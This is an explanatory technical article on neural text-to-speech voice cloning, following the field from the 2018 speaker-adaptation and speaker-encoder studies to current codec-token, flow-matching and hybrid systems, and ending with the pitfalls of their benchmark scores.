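Both teams started with a multi-speaker model, a single network trained on recordings of many people. The speakers share almost all of the network's parameters, but each has a speaker embedding that determines which voice the network produces. Such a model can normally speak only in the voices it was trained on. In *VoiceLoop*, Taigman, Wolf and colleagues (2017) at Facebook got around this by freezing the trained network and searching for a new embedding that made its output match a new speaker's recordings.

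*Neural Voice Cloning with a Few Samples* (Arık, Chen and colleagues, 2018), from Baidu, compared this approach with two others. The model has shared parameters W and an embedding e_s for each speaker s. Given a text, it produces the speech f(text, e_s; W), and a loss function L measures how much this differs from the real recording. Training finds the parameters Ŵ and embeddings ê_s that give the lowest average loss over all the training speakers.

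The cheapest form of speaker adaptation keeps Ŵ fixed and fits only a new embedding e to the target speaker's recordings:

minimise over e: average of L(f(text, e; Ŵ), audio)

In Baidu's model, e has only 128 numbers, so the search has little room to overfit. But it also can't capture anything about the speaker that the frozen network is unable to reproduce.

Whole-model adaptation changes the shared parameters as well, starting from their trained values:

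minimise over W and e: average of L(f(text, e; W), audio)

This gives the model far more freedom, because W has about 25 million numbers. It also makes overfitting likely, meaning the model fits the few available sentences so closely that it gets worse at saying new ones. Arık and colleagues therefore had to stop training early.

The third method, speaker encoding, is a form of zero-shot cloning. A speaker encoder g predicts the embedding directly from some clips of the person. When Arık and colleagues trained the encoder together with the speech model, using the same loss L, it tended to produce an average voice for everyone. This resembles the blurred spectrograms of Tacotron 2, where predicting an average also kept the loss low.

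Their solution was to train the speech model first and then use its embeddings as the correct answers for the encoder:

minimise over Θ: average of |g(clips of s; Θ) − ê_s|

Θ stands for the encoder's parameters, and the bars mean the sum of the absolute differences between matching entries in two lists of numbers. If a speaker's embedding began with 0.2 and −0.5 and the encoder predicted 0.3 and −0.1, those two entries would add 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5 to the error. Predicting an average embedding now gives a large error, because it is far from most of the real ones. Afterwards, the team could train both networks together for a while, so that the speech model learned to compensate for the encoder's mistakes.

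The embeddings had some structure. When Arık and colleagues took the embedding of a British man, subtracted the average male embedding and added the average female one, the model spoke like a British woman.

### What each method cost

| | Embedding only | Whole model | Speaker encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs a transcript of the clips | Yes | Yes | No |
| Time to clone a voice | About 8 hours | 0.5 to 5 minutes | 1.5 to 3.5 seconds |
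| Numbers stored per speaker | 128 | About 25 million | 512 |

Embedding-only adaptation took hours to fit 128 numbers, while whole-model adaptation took minutes to fit 25 million, because embedding-only adaptation needed many more training steps before it stopped improving. Whole-model adaptation needed only about 1,000 steps, even with 100 clips.

Storage was the main drawback of whole-model adaptation. At four bytes per number, each speaker would take up about 100 megabytes, compared with 2 kilobytes for an embedding from the encoder. For a million users, a service would need 100 terabytes instead of 2 gigabytes. Morioka, Zen and colleagues (2022), in *Residual Adapters for Few-Shot Text-to-Speech Speaker Adaptation*, later reduced the storage needed by adding small trainable modules to a frozen model. Each speaker required only about 0.1% of the full model's parameter count, and the results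 were competitive with full fine-tuning.

The encoder also had the advantage of needing no transcript. *Fitting New Speakers Based on a Short Untranscribed Sample* (2018), which came out in the same month as Baidu's paper and added an encoder to VoiceLoop, points out that most languages have no speech recogniser to transcribe the sample.

### How Baidu's clones sounded

Arık and colleagues trained their model on LibriSpeech, which contains 820 hours of audiobook recordings by 2,484 speakers. They then cloned the voices of the 108 speakers in VCTK, a collection of recordings by native English speakers with various accents. Each sample was one recorded sentence, typically about three seconds long, so ten samples lasted roughly half a minute.

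Workers on Mechanical Turk rated naturalness on the usual five-point scale. They rated similarity on a four-point scale, from 1 (absolutely sure two clips came from different speakers) to 4 (absolutely sure they came from the same speaker).

| Method | Naturalness, 1 sample | Naturalness, 10 samples | Similarity, 1 sample | Similarity, 10 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding only | 2.27 | 2.67 | 2.66 | 2.95 |
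| Whole model | 2.32 | 3.16 | 2.59 | 3.16 |
| Speaker encoder | 2.76 | 2.79 | 2.48 | 2.85 |
| Encoder, with joint training | 2.93 | 2.99 | 2.59 | 2.77 |

The margins of error are between 0.08 and 0.12. Real recordings scored 4.66 for naturalness and 3.91 for similarity to another recording of the same person.

The encoder produced the most natural speech from a single sample, but whole-model adaptation was better on both measures with ten. This is probably because whole-model adaptation adjusts 25 million parameters, which can capture a lot of detail but need enough speech to learn it from.

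The improvement was not steady, though. Whole-model adaptation scored 2.98 for naturalness with three samples, 2.67 with five and 3.16 with ten. Nothing in the method obviously explains the drop at five samples, which is too large to fit within the margins of error. The team ran each evaluation separately, so the panels may have differed, and small gaps in the table are weak evidence.

Clips of two different people scored 1.52 for similarity. The best clones scored 3.16, about 69% of the way from that score to the score for clips of the same person. Whole-model adaptation with one sample got 45% of the way.

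Baidu's clones did not sound very natural either, mostly because the underlying model scored only 2.61 before any cloning. It used Griffin-Lim as its vocoder and was trained on LibriSpeech, whose recordings were made for training speech recognisers and are noisier than those made for speech synthesis. Arık and colleagues suggested replacing Griffin-Lim with WaveNet, as Tacotron 2 had done. Adapting the whole model could raise the score above 2.61 because the cleaner VCTK clips partly overrode what the model had learned from LibriSpeech.

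The team then trained on 84 of the VCTK speakers and cloned 16 others. With 100 samples, whole-model adaptation reached 3.38 for naturalness and 3.14 for similarity. Embedding-only adaptation stayed at about 2.4 for similarity, whether it had one sample or 100. A model trained on so few speakers learns only some of the ways voices differ, and an embedding can't represent differences the model hasn't learned. The speaker encoder also worked poorly on new voices after training on so few people.

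### Google's three separate networks

Google researchers Jia, Zhang and colleagues addressed the shortage of training speakers in *Transfer Learning from Speaker Verification to Multispeaker Text-To-Speech Synthesis* (2018). They built a zero-shot system from three independently trained networks.

The first is the speaker encoder, which was trained for speaker verification. Training gave clips of the same speaker embeddings with high cosine similarity and moved the embeddings of different speakers far apart. The encoder cuts a reference clip into 0.8-second windows that overlap by half, computes a 256-number embedding for each window and averages the results.

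The second network, the synthesiser, is a version of Tacotron 2 that reads speech sounds instead of letters. Jia and colleagues attached the speaker embedding to every list of numbers that the text encoder produces, so the decoder has the speaker's characteristics available whichever part of the text it is reading. They kept the speaker encoder frozen while training the synthesiser.

The third network is a WaveNet vocoder trained on many voices. Its only input is the mel spectrogram, which already contains the necessary information about the speaker.

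Training the synthesiser and the speaker encoder separately let Google use different data for each. A synthesiser needs clean recordings with transcripts, which are expensive. A speaker encoder needs only clips labelled by speaker, and background noise even helps it learn what to ignore. Jia and colleagues trained theirs on 36 million voice searches from 18,000 people in the United States. Baidu's encoder learned from the speech model's own embeddings, so it could not learn from more speakers than that model had.

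### Natural speech, but a doubtful likeness

Jia and colleagues trained one synthesiser and vocoder on VCTK and another pair on LibriSpeech. They tested each pair on speakers from its training data and on new speakers from the same collection, using a reference clip of about five seconds for each speaker. Listeners rated naturalness and similarity from 1 to 5.

| Speakers | Naturalness of clones | Naturalness of recordings | Similarity of clones | Similarity of two recordings of one person |
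|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCTK, in training data | 4.07 | 4.43 | 4.22 | 4.67 |
| VCTK, new | 4.20 | 4.49 | 3.28 | 4.67 |
| LibriSpeech, in training data | 3.89 | 4.49 | 3.28 | 4.33 |
| LibriSpeech, new | 4.12 | 4.42 | 3.03 | 4.33 |

For new VCTK speakers, the clones scored 0.29 points below real recordings in naturalness and 1.39 points below in similarity. These gaps are not directly comparable because the two scales measure different things. Recordings of two different VCTK speakers of the same gender scored 2.25 for similarity. The clones scored 3.28, less than halfway from that score to the 4.67 for real recordings of the same person.

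The VCTK speakers in the training data scored 4.22, about 81% of the way. The synthesiser could therefore reproduce a voice well from 256 numbers if it had trained on that voice, but it had trouble with embeddings unlike those in its training data. Jia and colleagues report that the new voices matched broad features such as gender and pitch range but missed finer details such as the person's characteristic prosody.

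Surprisingly, new speakers scored slightly higher for naturalness than familiar ones. Jia and colleagues trace this to the reference clips, which they chose at random. If a clip had an uneven or theatrical delivery, the clone sometimes copied it. The encoder was supposed to capture only the voice, but it also captured some of the prosody.

Clone quality also varied widely between speakers, which the averages don't show. One new VCTK speaker's clone scored 4.48 for naturalness, close to the 4.57 of her real recordings, while another's scored half a point lower than his real recordings.

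Lengthening the reference clip from one second to three raised similarity from 2.85 to 3.31, but scores then levelled off, with 3.28 at five seconds and 3.18 at ten. Jia and colleagues attribute this to the small size of the embedding, which cannot hold the extra detail in a longer recording. In Baidu's tests, by contrast, whole-model adaptation kept improving as the number of samples grew, because it could store the added information throughout the network.

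### When the voices came from another collection

Jia and colleagues also used each synthesiser to clone speakers from the other collection. Both still sounded natural, but the likeness suffered:

| Synthesiser trained on | Speakers cloned from | Naturalness | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCTK (98 speakers) | LibriSpeech | 4.28 | 1.82 |
| LibriSpeech (about 1,200 speakers) | VCTK | 4.01 | 2.77 |

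The naturalness score of 4.28 in the first row was as high as any the system achieved. But the similarity score in that row was 1.82, and two different LibriSpeech speakers of the same gender scored 1.83, so listeners found the clone about as unlike the target speaker as a different person would be.

The synthesiser trained on LibriSpeech did better, probably because its training data included twelve times as many speakers. A large training set for the speaker encoder was not enough if the synthesiser was trained on only about 100 voices, because the synthesiser could not properly use most of the embeddings it received.

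The clones also sometimes had the wrong accent. Most VCTK speakers are British, but the speaker encoder had learned only from North American speech. The instructions did not tell listeners how to treat accents, so some probably marked these clones as different people, though a few commented that the tone and inflection matched well despite the accent. Accents may therefore explain part of the similarity gap on VCTK, but clones of new LibriSpeech speakers, who are mostly American, also fell 1.30 points short.

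### More speakers for the encoder

To find out how much the encoder's training data mattered, Jia and colleagues trained it on five different sets. Some of these sets included VoxCeleb and VoxCeleb2, which are large public collections of speech labelled by speaker. They trained the synthesiser on the same LibriSpeech data each time and tested every version on new LibriSpeech speakers.

| Encoder's training data | Speakers | Naturalness | Similarity | Equal error rate |
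|---|---|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech, clean part | 1,200 | 3.73 | 2.23 | 16.6% |
| LibriSpeech, other part | 1,200 | 3.60 | 2.27 | 15.3% |
| LibriSpeech, other part, and VoxCeleb | 2,400 | 3.83 | 2.43 | 12.0% |
| The same, plus VoxCeleb2 | 8,400 | 3.82 | 2.54 | 10.1% |
| Google voice searches | 18,000 | 4.12 | 3.03 | 5.1% |

Similarity rose from 2.23 to 3.03 as the number of speakers grew from 1,200 to 18,000. The equal error rate (lower is better in this test) fell by more than two-thirds.

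The number of speakers probably doesn't explain the whole improvement. A sevenfold increase, from 1,200 to 8,400 speakers, added about 0.3 points, while roughly doubling the number to 18,000 added almost 0.5. The Google set also had 36 million clips, compared with about 1.2 million in the two VoxCeleb collections together, and its recordings were of a different kind. The encoders in the first two rows were smaller networks as well. The experiment shows that much more and better data made the clones more like their targets, but it can't separate the effect of extra speakers from that of extra clips.

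Training the networks separately allowed the encoder to learn from speech that was useless for training a synthesiser. Separate training did not improve the likeness by itself. When Jia and colleagues trained the encoder and synthesiser together on LibriSpeech, similarity for new speakers was 2.44, slightly higher than the 2.23 from training them separately on the same data.

### Clones that resembled each other

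Jia and colleagues then checked whether software could tell the cloned voices from the real ones. They trained a new verification network on 113,000 speakers, so that the test would not depend on the encoder inside the cloning system. They registered ten LibriSpeech speakers and their ten clones as 20 different people, and had the network match clips to voices.

The equal error rate was 2.86%, so the software seldom confused a clone with its original. Clips of a clone typically had a cosine similarity above 0.6 with the real speaker's voice, but above 0.7 with other clips of the same clone. In a plot of the embeddings, each clone formed its own tight cluster next to the real speaker's.

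This means that the errors were consistent. A clone's clips all differed from the real recordings in the same way, as if they came from another person with a similar voice. Random errors, such as one sentence a bit too nasal and the next too flat, would have scattered the clips around the real recordings. Jia and colleagues saw a benefit in the consistent difference because they were worried about impersonation and wanted their synthetic voices to be easy to identify.

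### Why naturalness came first

A speech model can learn to sound human from hundreds of hours of other people's speech, because breathing, smooth transitions between sounds and plausible pauses are much the same from one speaker to the next. The traits that make a person recognisable have to come from that person's own clips, and Google's system had to represent them with 256 numbers computed from a few seconds of audio.

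Google's results showed that a synthetic voice could sound reasonably natural without belonging to a real person. Jia and colleagues skipped the speaker encoder and gave the synthesiser random embeddings, which produced the voices of people who do not exist. These voices scored 3.65 for naturalness, not far below the 3.82 for clones of real people made with the same encoder training data.

A third study from 2018 supports these findings. In *Sample Efficient Adaptive Text-to-Speech*, Chen, Assael and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's sister company, applied Baidu's three strategies to WaveNet. Their best method fitted the embedding first and then briefly fine-tuned the whole network. For VCTK speakers, increasing the speech sample from ten seconds to as much as ten minutes raised the similarity score from 3.51 to 3.97 but left naturalness at 3.92.

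Real recordings scored 4.45 for naturalness and 4.59 for similarity in those tests, so listeners still noticed a difference. Given one real clip and one clone of the same VCTK speaker, verification software would have rated the real one closer to the speaker only about 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A clone can therefore get past software even when people notice a difference. The same kind of software had easily separated Google's clones from real speech, which suggests that fine-tuning removed much of the consistent deviation.

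Chen and colleagues' encoder scored only 2.19 for similarity on VCTK, even with up to ten minutes of speech, which was much worse than their fine-tuned model. In 2018, a user who wanted a close likeness had to supply minutes of clean, transcribed speech and fine-tune a model, which was slower and less convenient than zero-shot cloning.

Baidu's results fit this pattern less well, since its clones were weak on both measures. Progress on the two problems came in that order only for groups that started with a strong speech model, as Google and DeepMind did.

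### What has changed since

These results are now dated, but the gap between speakers in the training data and new speakers lasted for several years. *Zero-Shot Multi-Speaker Text-To-Speech with State-of-the-art Neural Speaker Embeddings* (2019) reports that better embeddings improved both naturalness and similarity for new speakers but did not close the gap. *Content-Dependent Fine-Grained Speaker Embedding for Zero-Shot Speaker Adaptation in Text-to-Speech Synthesis* (2022) tested systems on Chinese speech, and the best one still scored 4.11 for similarity on speakers from its training data and 3.51 on new ones.

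By 2025, zero-shot systems had overtaken the 2018 clones. In *MiniMax-Speech*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained a speaker encoder jointly with the speech model, which Baidu's team had not managed to do from scratch. On a standard automatic test, their zero-shot clones were about as similar to the reference clip as other real recordings of the same speakers were. The clones' average cosine similarity to the clip was 0.783 in Chinese and 0.692 in English, compared with 0.750 and 0.730 for the real recordings.

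Speaker adaptation is still used as an optional step. When more speech is available, Zhang and colleagues freeze the main model and fine-tune only the speaker's embedding, much as Baidu did in its eight-hour procedure. They found this most useful for people with strong accents or unusual voices.

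## How do current systems clone a voice from a few seconds of audio?

The cloning systems of 2018 either fine-tuned a model on the target speaker or reduced the reference clip to a few hundred numbers. Many current systems keep far more of the clip. Some turn it into tokens and have a language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, continue the sequence while following new text. Others treat the new speech as a gap in a recording and fill it in. Hybrid systems do both, and *CosyVoice 3* (Du, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes them as a mainstream choice in industry.

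Several of these systems now score better than recordings of real people on a standard automatic test. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the score partly reflects how easy the speech is to transcribe.

### Speech as a sequence of tokens

A language model repeatedly picks the next item from a fixed list, such as the letters or words that make up text. A waveform has no such list, so a neural codec creates one. Codecs were originally a way to compress audio for transmission. An encoder network turns each short stretch of sound into a set of numbers, and a quantiser replaces that set with the closest entry in a codebook. The entry's index is the codec token, and a decoder network can rebuild the sound from it.

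*Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced Microsoft's VALL-E, the first TTS system to use a language model in this way. VALL-E's codec, EnCodec, converts each second of audio from 24,000 samples into 75 lists of numbers.

A single codebook of 1,024 entries would reproduce speech poorly, so EnCodec uses eight, each encoding the error left by those before it. To store the number 7.36 in the same way, the first codebook would contain whole numbers and encode 7, leaving an error of 0.36. A codebook of tenths would then encode 0.4, leaving −0.04, which a codebook of hundredths would encode exactly. In EnCodec, the first codebooks capture broad properties such as the speaker's identity, and the later ones add fine acoustic detail.

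Ten seconds of speech, originally 240,000 samples, becomes a grid of 750 columns and eight rows, or 6,000 tokens. Each token takes 10 bits, so a second of speech needs 6,000 bits instead of 384,000.

### VALL-E, step by step

To clone a voice from a three-second clip, VALL-E goes through five steps:

1. It converts the clip's transcript and the new text into speech sounds and joins them into one sequence.
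2. EnCodec turns the clip into a grid of 225 columns and eight rows of tokens.
3. A language model takes the speech sounds and the first row of the clip's tokens. It then predicts the first row for the new speech, one token at a time, until it produces an end marker.
4. A second network fills in the other seven rows. It predicts all the tokens in a row at once, using the text, the whole clip and the rows above.
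5. EnCodec's decoder turns the finished grid into sound.

If c₁, …, c_T are the first-row tokens of the new speech, the language model computes

p(c₁, …, c_T | text, clip) = p(c₁ | text, clip) × p(c₂ | c₁, text, clip) × … × p(c_T | c₁, …, c_T₋₁, text, clip)

VALL-E's first stage uses a formula of the same form as WaveNet's, but it makes 75 predictions for each second of audio, while WaveNet made 16,000. The second stage adds only seven passes, however long the sentence is.

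People talk at different speeds, so the length of the new speech isn't known in advance. The language model therefore has to generate the first row one token at a time, which determines the length. The other rows can then be generated in parallel.

VALL-E copies a voice without being explicitly instructed to, because it learned to continue recordings in which the same person kept talking in the same room. The most probable continuation of a clip is therefore more speech from that person. When the clip had an echo or an angry tone, the new speech usually had it too. Removing the clip from the language model's input cut the average embedding similarity from 0.585 to 0.236, even though the second network still received the clip.

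This kind of training needs no studio recordings. Wang, Chen and colleagues used 60,000 hours of English audiobooks read by about 7,000 speakers, a hundred times the 600 hours they give as the upper end for earlier systems. The recordings had no transcripts, so the team transcribed them with a speech recogniser and accepted some mistakes.

Listeners compared VALL-E's clones of 40 new speakers from LibriSpeech with real recordings. The clones scored 4.38 out of 5 for similarity, and the recordings scored 4.5. Google's 2018 clones had scored 1.30 points below real recordings on the same collection, though with different raters. On VCTK, which has more varied accents, VALL-E scored 3.81 and the recordings 4.29. The team attributed this larger gap to a lack of accented speakers in the audiobooks used for training.

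Longer clips also helped. On VCTK, embedding similarity rose from 0.382 with a three-second clip to 0.484 with a ten-second clip. Part of this rise comes from the measure itself, because scores for real recordings of the same speakers also rose, from 0.546 to 0.620. The gap between cloned and real speech narrowed only from 0.164 to 0.136.

VALL-E's main weakness was accuracy. Its word error rate on LibriSpeech was 5.9%, compared with 2.2% for the real recordings, and it sometimes slurred, skipped or repeated words. Tacotron 2's attention mechanism tracked which characters it had already covered, but VALL-E had no such constraint to keep it moving through the text in order.

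### What VALL-E 2 changed

*VALL-E 2* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) traced much of this instability to the way VALL-E chose its tokens. At each step, the language model gives every token in the codebook a probability, and VALL-E drew at random from all of them, so it occasionally drew a very unlikely one. Later tokens depend on earlier ones, so one bad draw could spoil the rest of a word.

A common remedy, nucleus sampling, draws only from the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen threshold. Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05. With a threshold of 0.8, the system keeps the first two and draws them with probabilities of 0.625 and 0.375. But a low threshold can make the model repeat the same tokens indefinitely. After a run of silence tokens, for example, more silence may be the most likely continuation, and the model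 never goes back to producing speech.

VALL-E 2 switches between nucleus sampling and sampling from the full list of tokens. It first draws a token by nucleus sampling. If that token has appeared more than once in the last ten positions, it discards the token and draws again from the full list. This repetition-aware sampling cut the word error rate from 3.1% for a retrained VALL-E to 1.5%. The real recordings scored 1.6%, and the team claimed human parity based on this comparison and its listening tests.

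The second change was to predict several columns in one step. Predicting two at a time halved the number of steps and left the word error rate at 1.5%. Predicting four at a time raised the error rate to 2.2%, and predicting eight raised it to 4.2%.

Neither change removed the limits of the codec. When Chen, Liu and colleagues encoded real recordings with EnCodec and decoded them again, the recordings' similarity to another clip of the same speaker fell from 0.779 to 0.715. VALL-E 2's clones scored 0.643, so the codec probably accounts for nearly half of the gap between the clones and the original recordings.

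### Filling in the gap with flow matching

A second family of systems avoids tokens and generates the whole spectrogram at once. In *F5-TTS*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2024) trained a network to fill in missing parts of a recording's mel spectrogram. They hid between 70% and 100% of the frames, and the network filled them in from the remaining frames and the full text. To clone a voice, the user supplies a reference clip as the visible part, and the network fills in the speech for the new sentence.

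F5-TTS fills the gap by flow matching, a method that gradually turns random noise into data. Let x₁ be the real spectrogram, x₀ a grid of random noise of the same size, and t a number between 0 and 1. Training mixes the two:

x_t = (1 − t) x₀ + t x₁

At t = 0 the mixture is pure noise, and at t = 1 it is the real spectrogram. The direct route from one to the other has the constant velocity x₁ − x₀. The network v_θ has to predict that velocity from the mixture, and its training objective is

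minimise over θ: average of ‖v_θ(x_t, t, visible speech, text) − (x₁ − x₀)‖²

If a cell of the grid has a noise value of −1 and a real value of 3, the mixture at t = 0.25 is 0.75 × (−1) + 0.25 × 3 = 0, and the correct answer is 3 − (−1) = 4.

The trained system generates speech without a real spectrogram to aim for. It starts from noise, predicts a velocity, moves a small step in that direction and repeats, typically 32 times. A vocoder then turns the resulting spectrogram into sound.

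The objective is a squared error, which in Tacotron 2 led to blurred spectrograms. Flow matching largely avoids the blur because it makes its prediction in many steps. Suppose again that the energy in some band is equally likely to be 2 or 6. At the start, the best prediction points towards the average, 4. But halfway along, mixtures that end at 2 cluster around 1, and those that end at 6 cluster around 3. If the current value is 2.8, it almost certainly belongs to the second cluster, so the network's next predictions point to 6. The random starting noise determines whether the system ends at 2 or 6, and it seldom ends in between.

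F5-TTS also has to match the text to the sound without data on when each letter occurs. Chen, Niu and colleagues pad the text with filler symbols until it is as long as the spectrogram, and the network learns to spread the letters out. The system therefore needs the length of the speech in advance, which it estimates from the number of characters. If the speaker took four seconds to say 50 characters in the clip, the system allows eight seconds for 100. A clip with long pauses would therefore make the cloned speech slow.

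The early steps matter most, since they settle which sounds go where, while the later ones add detail. F5-TTS therefore takes smaller steps at the beginning. It replaces evenly spaced values u with

t = u + s × (cos(πu/2) − 1 + u)

where s controls the shift. With s = −1, this simplifies to t = 1 − cos(πu/2), and u = 0.5 gives t = 0.29. The system then spends half of its steps on the first 29% of the route. This adjustment works on an already trained model.

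F5-TTS was trained on about 95,000 hours of English and Chinese speech, and it generates ten seconds of audio in about 1.5 seconds. But Xiang, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS* that systems of this type refine a whole utterance together, which makes it harder to start playing the audio before the utterance is finished. This is a problem for voice assistants, which need to start speaking almost immediately.

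### Coarse tokens first, detail afterwards

Hybrid systems use a language model to predict speech tokens and flow matching to turn them into sound. In Alibaba's CosyVoice 3, the language model predicts 25 tokens for each second of speech. A flow-matching network converts these into a mel spectrogram in the target voice, and a vocoder produces the waveform.

These tokens differ from EnCodec's, which are designed to rebuild the waveform. Du and colleagues inserted a bottleneck in the middle of a speech-understanding network, letting only one token through for every 40 milliseconds of audio. The second half of the network was then trained to transcribe the speech and identify its language, emotion, background events and speaker from the tokens alone. After 530,000 hours of this training, the tokens contained mostly what a listener would need to follow the speech. The flow-matching network can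 supply the remaining acoustic detail.

The bottleneck in Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS, which builds on CosyVoice 3, reduces each moment of speech to ten numbers and rounds each number to one of three levels, which gives 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible tokens. The system uses 12.5 tokens a second, so ten seconds of speech takes 125 predictions, compared with VALL-E's 750. At this rate, it needs the large vocabulary to stay accurate. With 6,561 possible tokens, halving the rate from 25 to 12.5 tokens a second raised the English word error rate from 2.57% to 3.21%. Expanding the vocabulary to 59,049 at the lower rate reduced the error rate to 2.37%.

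Training sets have grown too. CosyVoice 3 was trained on a million hours of speech in nine languages, much of it from online audiobooks, videos and podcasts. Du and colleagues transcribed the multilingual recordings with several speech recognisers and kept only those whose transcripts differed by less than 15% on average. Alibaba's Qwen team reports training on more than five million hours (*Qwen3-TTS Technical Report*, 2026), over 80 times as much as VALL-E had.

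Qwen3-TTS can clone a voice from three seconds of audio and comes in two designs. One is a hybrid that uses 25 tokens for each second of speech. The other is closer to VALL-E and represents each second of speech as 12.5 columns of 16 tokens. Its small decoder can deliver the first audio after 97 milliseconds. Other recent systems, such as VoxCPM2 and Dots.TTS, still generate speech step by step but predict short patches of continuous numbers instead of tokens. Xiang and colleagues note that this avoids the loss from rounding but makes the systems more sensitive to errors that build up from one step to the next.

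Continuing a clip as VALL-E does requires a transcript of it, which is a problem when the user doesn't speak the language of the recording. For this reason, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) brought back the speaker encoder in *Confucius4-TTS*, a hybrid from the Chinese company NetEase Youdao. They train the encoder together with the language model on pairs of recordings by the same person. The flow-matching network separately receives the clip's spectrogram, so the system does not depend on the encoder's embedding alone.

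Confucius4-TTS can also continue the clip when a transcript is available. In English, this raised the similarity from 0.700 to 0.715 but raised the word error rate from 1.49% to 1.68%.

### Training against mistakes

Ordinary training teaches a model to predict the next token in real speech, but it does not directly penalise the model for skipping a word when it generates speech itself. Developers now add a stage of reinforcement learning, in which the model produces speech, software scores it, and training makes high-scoring output more likely.

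Scoring finished audio is slow, because every attempt has to go through the flow-matching network and the vocoder. Du and colleagues score the tokens instead. A separate network, similar to a speech recogniser, reads them and estimates the probability of the intended text:

reward = log P(text | tokens)

A clearly spoken word with a probability of 0.9 contributes −0.1 to the reward, while a garbled one with a probability of 0.01 contributes −4.6. Training then maximises

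average reward − β × D_KL(new model ‖ original model)

The second term grows as the new model's token probabilities move away from the original ones, and β sets its weight. Without this term, training could drift towards odd token sequences that score well but sound wrong. Du and colleagues also replace the random choice of tokens with a smooth approximation, so they can calculate directly how each probability should change instead of using trial and error.

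For the larger version of CosyVoice 3, this cut the English word error rate from 2.21% to 1.45%, but speaker similarity fell from 0.720 to 0.695. The main reward measured only whether the words were right, so it did not penalize a loss of similarity.

Xiang and colleagues use a broader reward that scores accuracy, length, pauses and variety. The variety term is meant to prevent mechanical speech. Their system generates several attempts at each sentence and compares each attempt's score with the group's average. A second round of training then trains the flow-matching network to improve similarity to the speaker, ease of transcription and predicted audio quality.

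They nevertheless found that pushing error rates lower "consistently comes at the expense of speech naturalness and expressiveness", and chose to stop short of the lowest possible rate. The three rewards in the second round are also the same kinds of measure the team uses to evaluate the finished system, so an improvement on them is weak evidence that listeners would hear a difference.

### Results on the Seed-TTS test

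Most developers report results on the Seed-TTS test set. It has 1,088 English samples from Common Voice, a collection of recordings by volunteers, and 2,020 Chinese samples from the DiDiSpeech collection. Each sample consists of a reference clip and a sentence to speak in that voice. One speech recogniser transcribes the English output and another transcribes the Chinese. A speaker-recognition network measures how similar the generated voice is to the one in the clip.

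| System | Method | English WER | English similarity | Chinese character error rate | Chinese similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human recordings | – | 2.14% | 0.734 | 1.26% | 0.755 |
| Human recordings passed through a vocoder | – | 2.17% | 0.700 | 1.27% | 0.720 |
| F5-TTS (2024) | Flow matching | 1.83% | 0.647 | 1.56% | 0.741 |
| CosyVoice 3 (2025) | Hybrid | 1.45% | 0.695 | 0.71% | 0.775 |
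| Qwen3-TTS | Codec tokens | 1.24% | 0.714 | 0.77% | 0.770 |
| Dots.TTS | Continuous patches | 1.30% | 0.771 | 0.94% | 0.810 |
| Confucius4-TTS | Hybrid | 1.49% | 0.700 | 0.94% | 0.765 |
| LongCat-AudioDiT | Diffusion | 1.50% | 0.786 | 1.09% | 0.818 |
| Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS | Hybrid | 1.54% | 0.762 | 0.84% | 0.792 |
| VoxCPM2 | Continuous patches | 1.84% | 0.753 | 0.97% | 0.795 |

The values for CosyVoice 3 after reinforcement learning are from Du and colleagues. The values for Confucius4-TTS and the similarity scores for Qwen3-TTS are from Wang, Wang and colleagues, and the rest are from Xiang and colleagues. LongCat-AudioDiT uses diffusion, which is closely related to flow matching and also starts from noise.

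Every system in the table has a lower English word error rate than the human recordings, and four also have higher English similarity. Qwen3-TTS makes the fewest errors in English, while LongCat-AudioDiT has the highest similarity in both languages.

Small differences in the table mean little. Xiang and colleagues report an English word error rate of 1.84% for VoxCPM2, while Wang, Wang and colleagues report 1.70%. If the sentences average ten words, the two results differ by about 15 words over the whole test.

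The choice of speaker-recognition network can change whether a system scores above or below human recordings. On the network used in the table, VoxCPM2's English similarity is 0.753, compared with 0.734 for the human recordings. On a second network that Xiang and colleagues tried, VoxCPM2 scores 0.725 and the human recordings 0.742.

A clone can get a higher similarity score than the real speaker without sounding more like the person. The human score compares two separate recordings, and the speaker's mood or distance from the microphone may differ between them. A clone can copy these temporary features from the clip, as VALL-E did with echoes, and so match that clip more closely than the speaker's next recording would.

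### How a clone can have fewer errors than a person

The word error rate counts both the words a speaker gets wrong and the words the recogniser mishears. Suppose a volunteer reads 1,000 words and misreads one, and the recogniser mishears 20 others because of an accent and a noisy room. The rate is 2.1%. A clone might skip five of the same 1,000 words but speak so clearly that the recogniser mishears only ten. Its rate is 1.5%, although it got five times as many words wrong as the volunteer.

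Several features of current systems lower the error rate in this way. Reinforcement learning rewards speech that a recogniser-like network can decode. Cautious sampling favours the most typical pronunciation of each sound. Chen, Liu and colleagues call it the key to VALL-E 2's low error rate.

Developers can also generate several versions of a sentence and keep the best. Chen, Liu and colleagues generated each sentence five times with the original VALL-E and selected mainly by word error rate, which cut that rate from 3.1% to 0.8%. This was half the rate for the human recordings, which had not been selected this way.

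Clearer cloned speech can sound less like the original speaker. In *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models*, Mikheev, Vasilev and colleagues (2026) cloned 30 VCTK speakers with several systems. The larger Qwen3-TTS model had a word error rate of 0.74% and a speaker similarity of 0.674, as measured by one speaker-recognition network. The team's own system had a higher error rate, 5.76%, but also a higher similarity, 0.766. They argue that Qwen3-TTS is more accurate because it gives every speaker a clean, studio-like voice, while their system also copies the quirks of the recording.

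They have a stake in that explanation because their system made nearly eight times as many errors. But two other findings are consistent with it. Similarity fell after CosyVoice 3's reinforcement learning, and in the study of Mandarin accents, clones were easier to understand than the original speakers but less like them.

### What companies sell

*Gemini 3.8 TTS can design voices from prompts and clone them* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Google's models, released in September 2026, clone a voice from 30 seconds of speech after a consent check. Customers can also choose from more than 2,000 ready-made voices or describe a new one in words.

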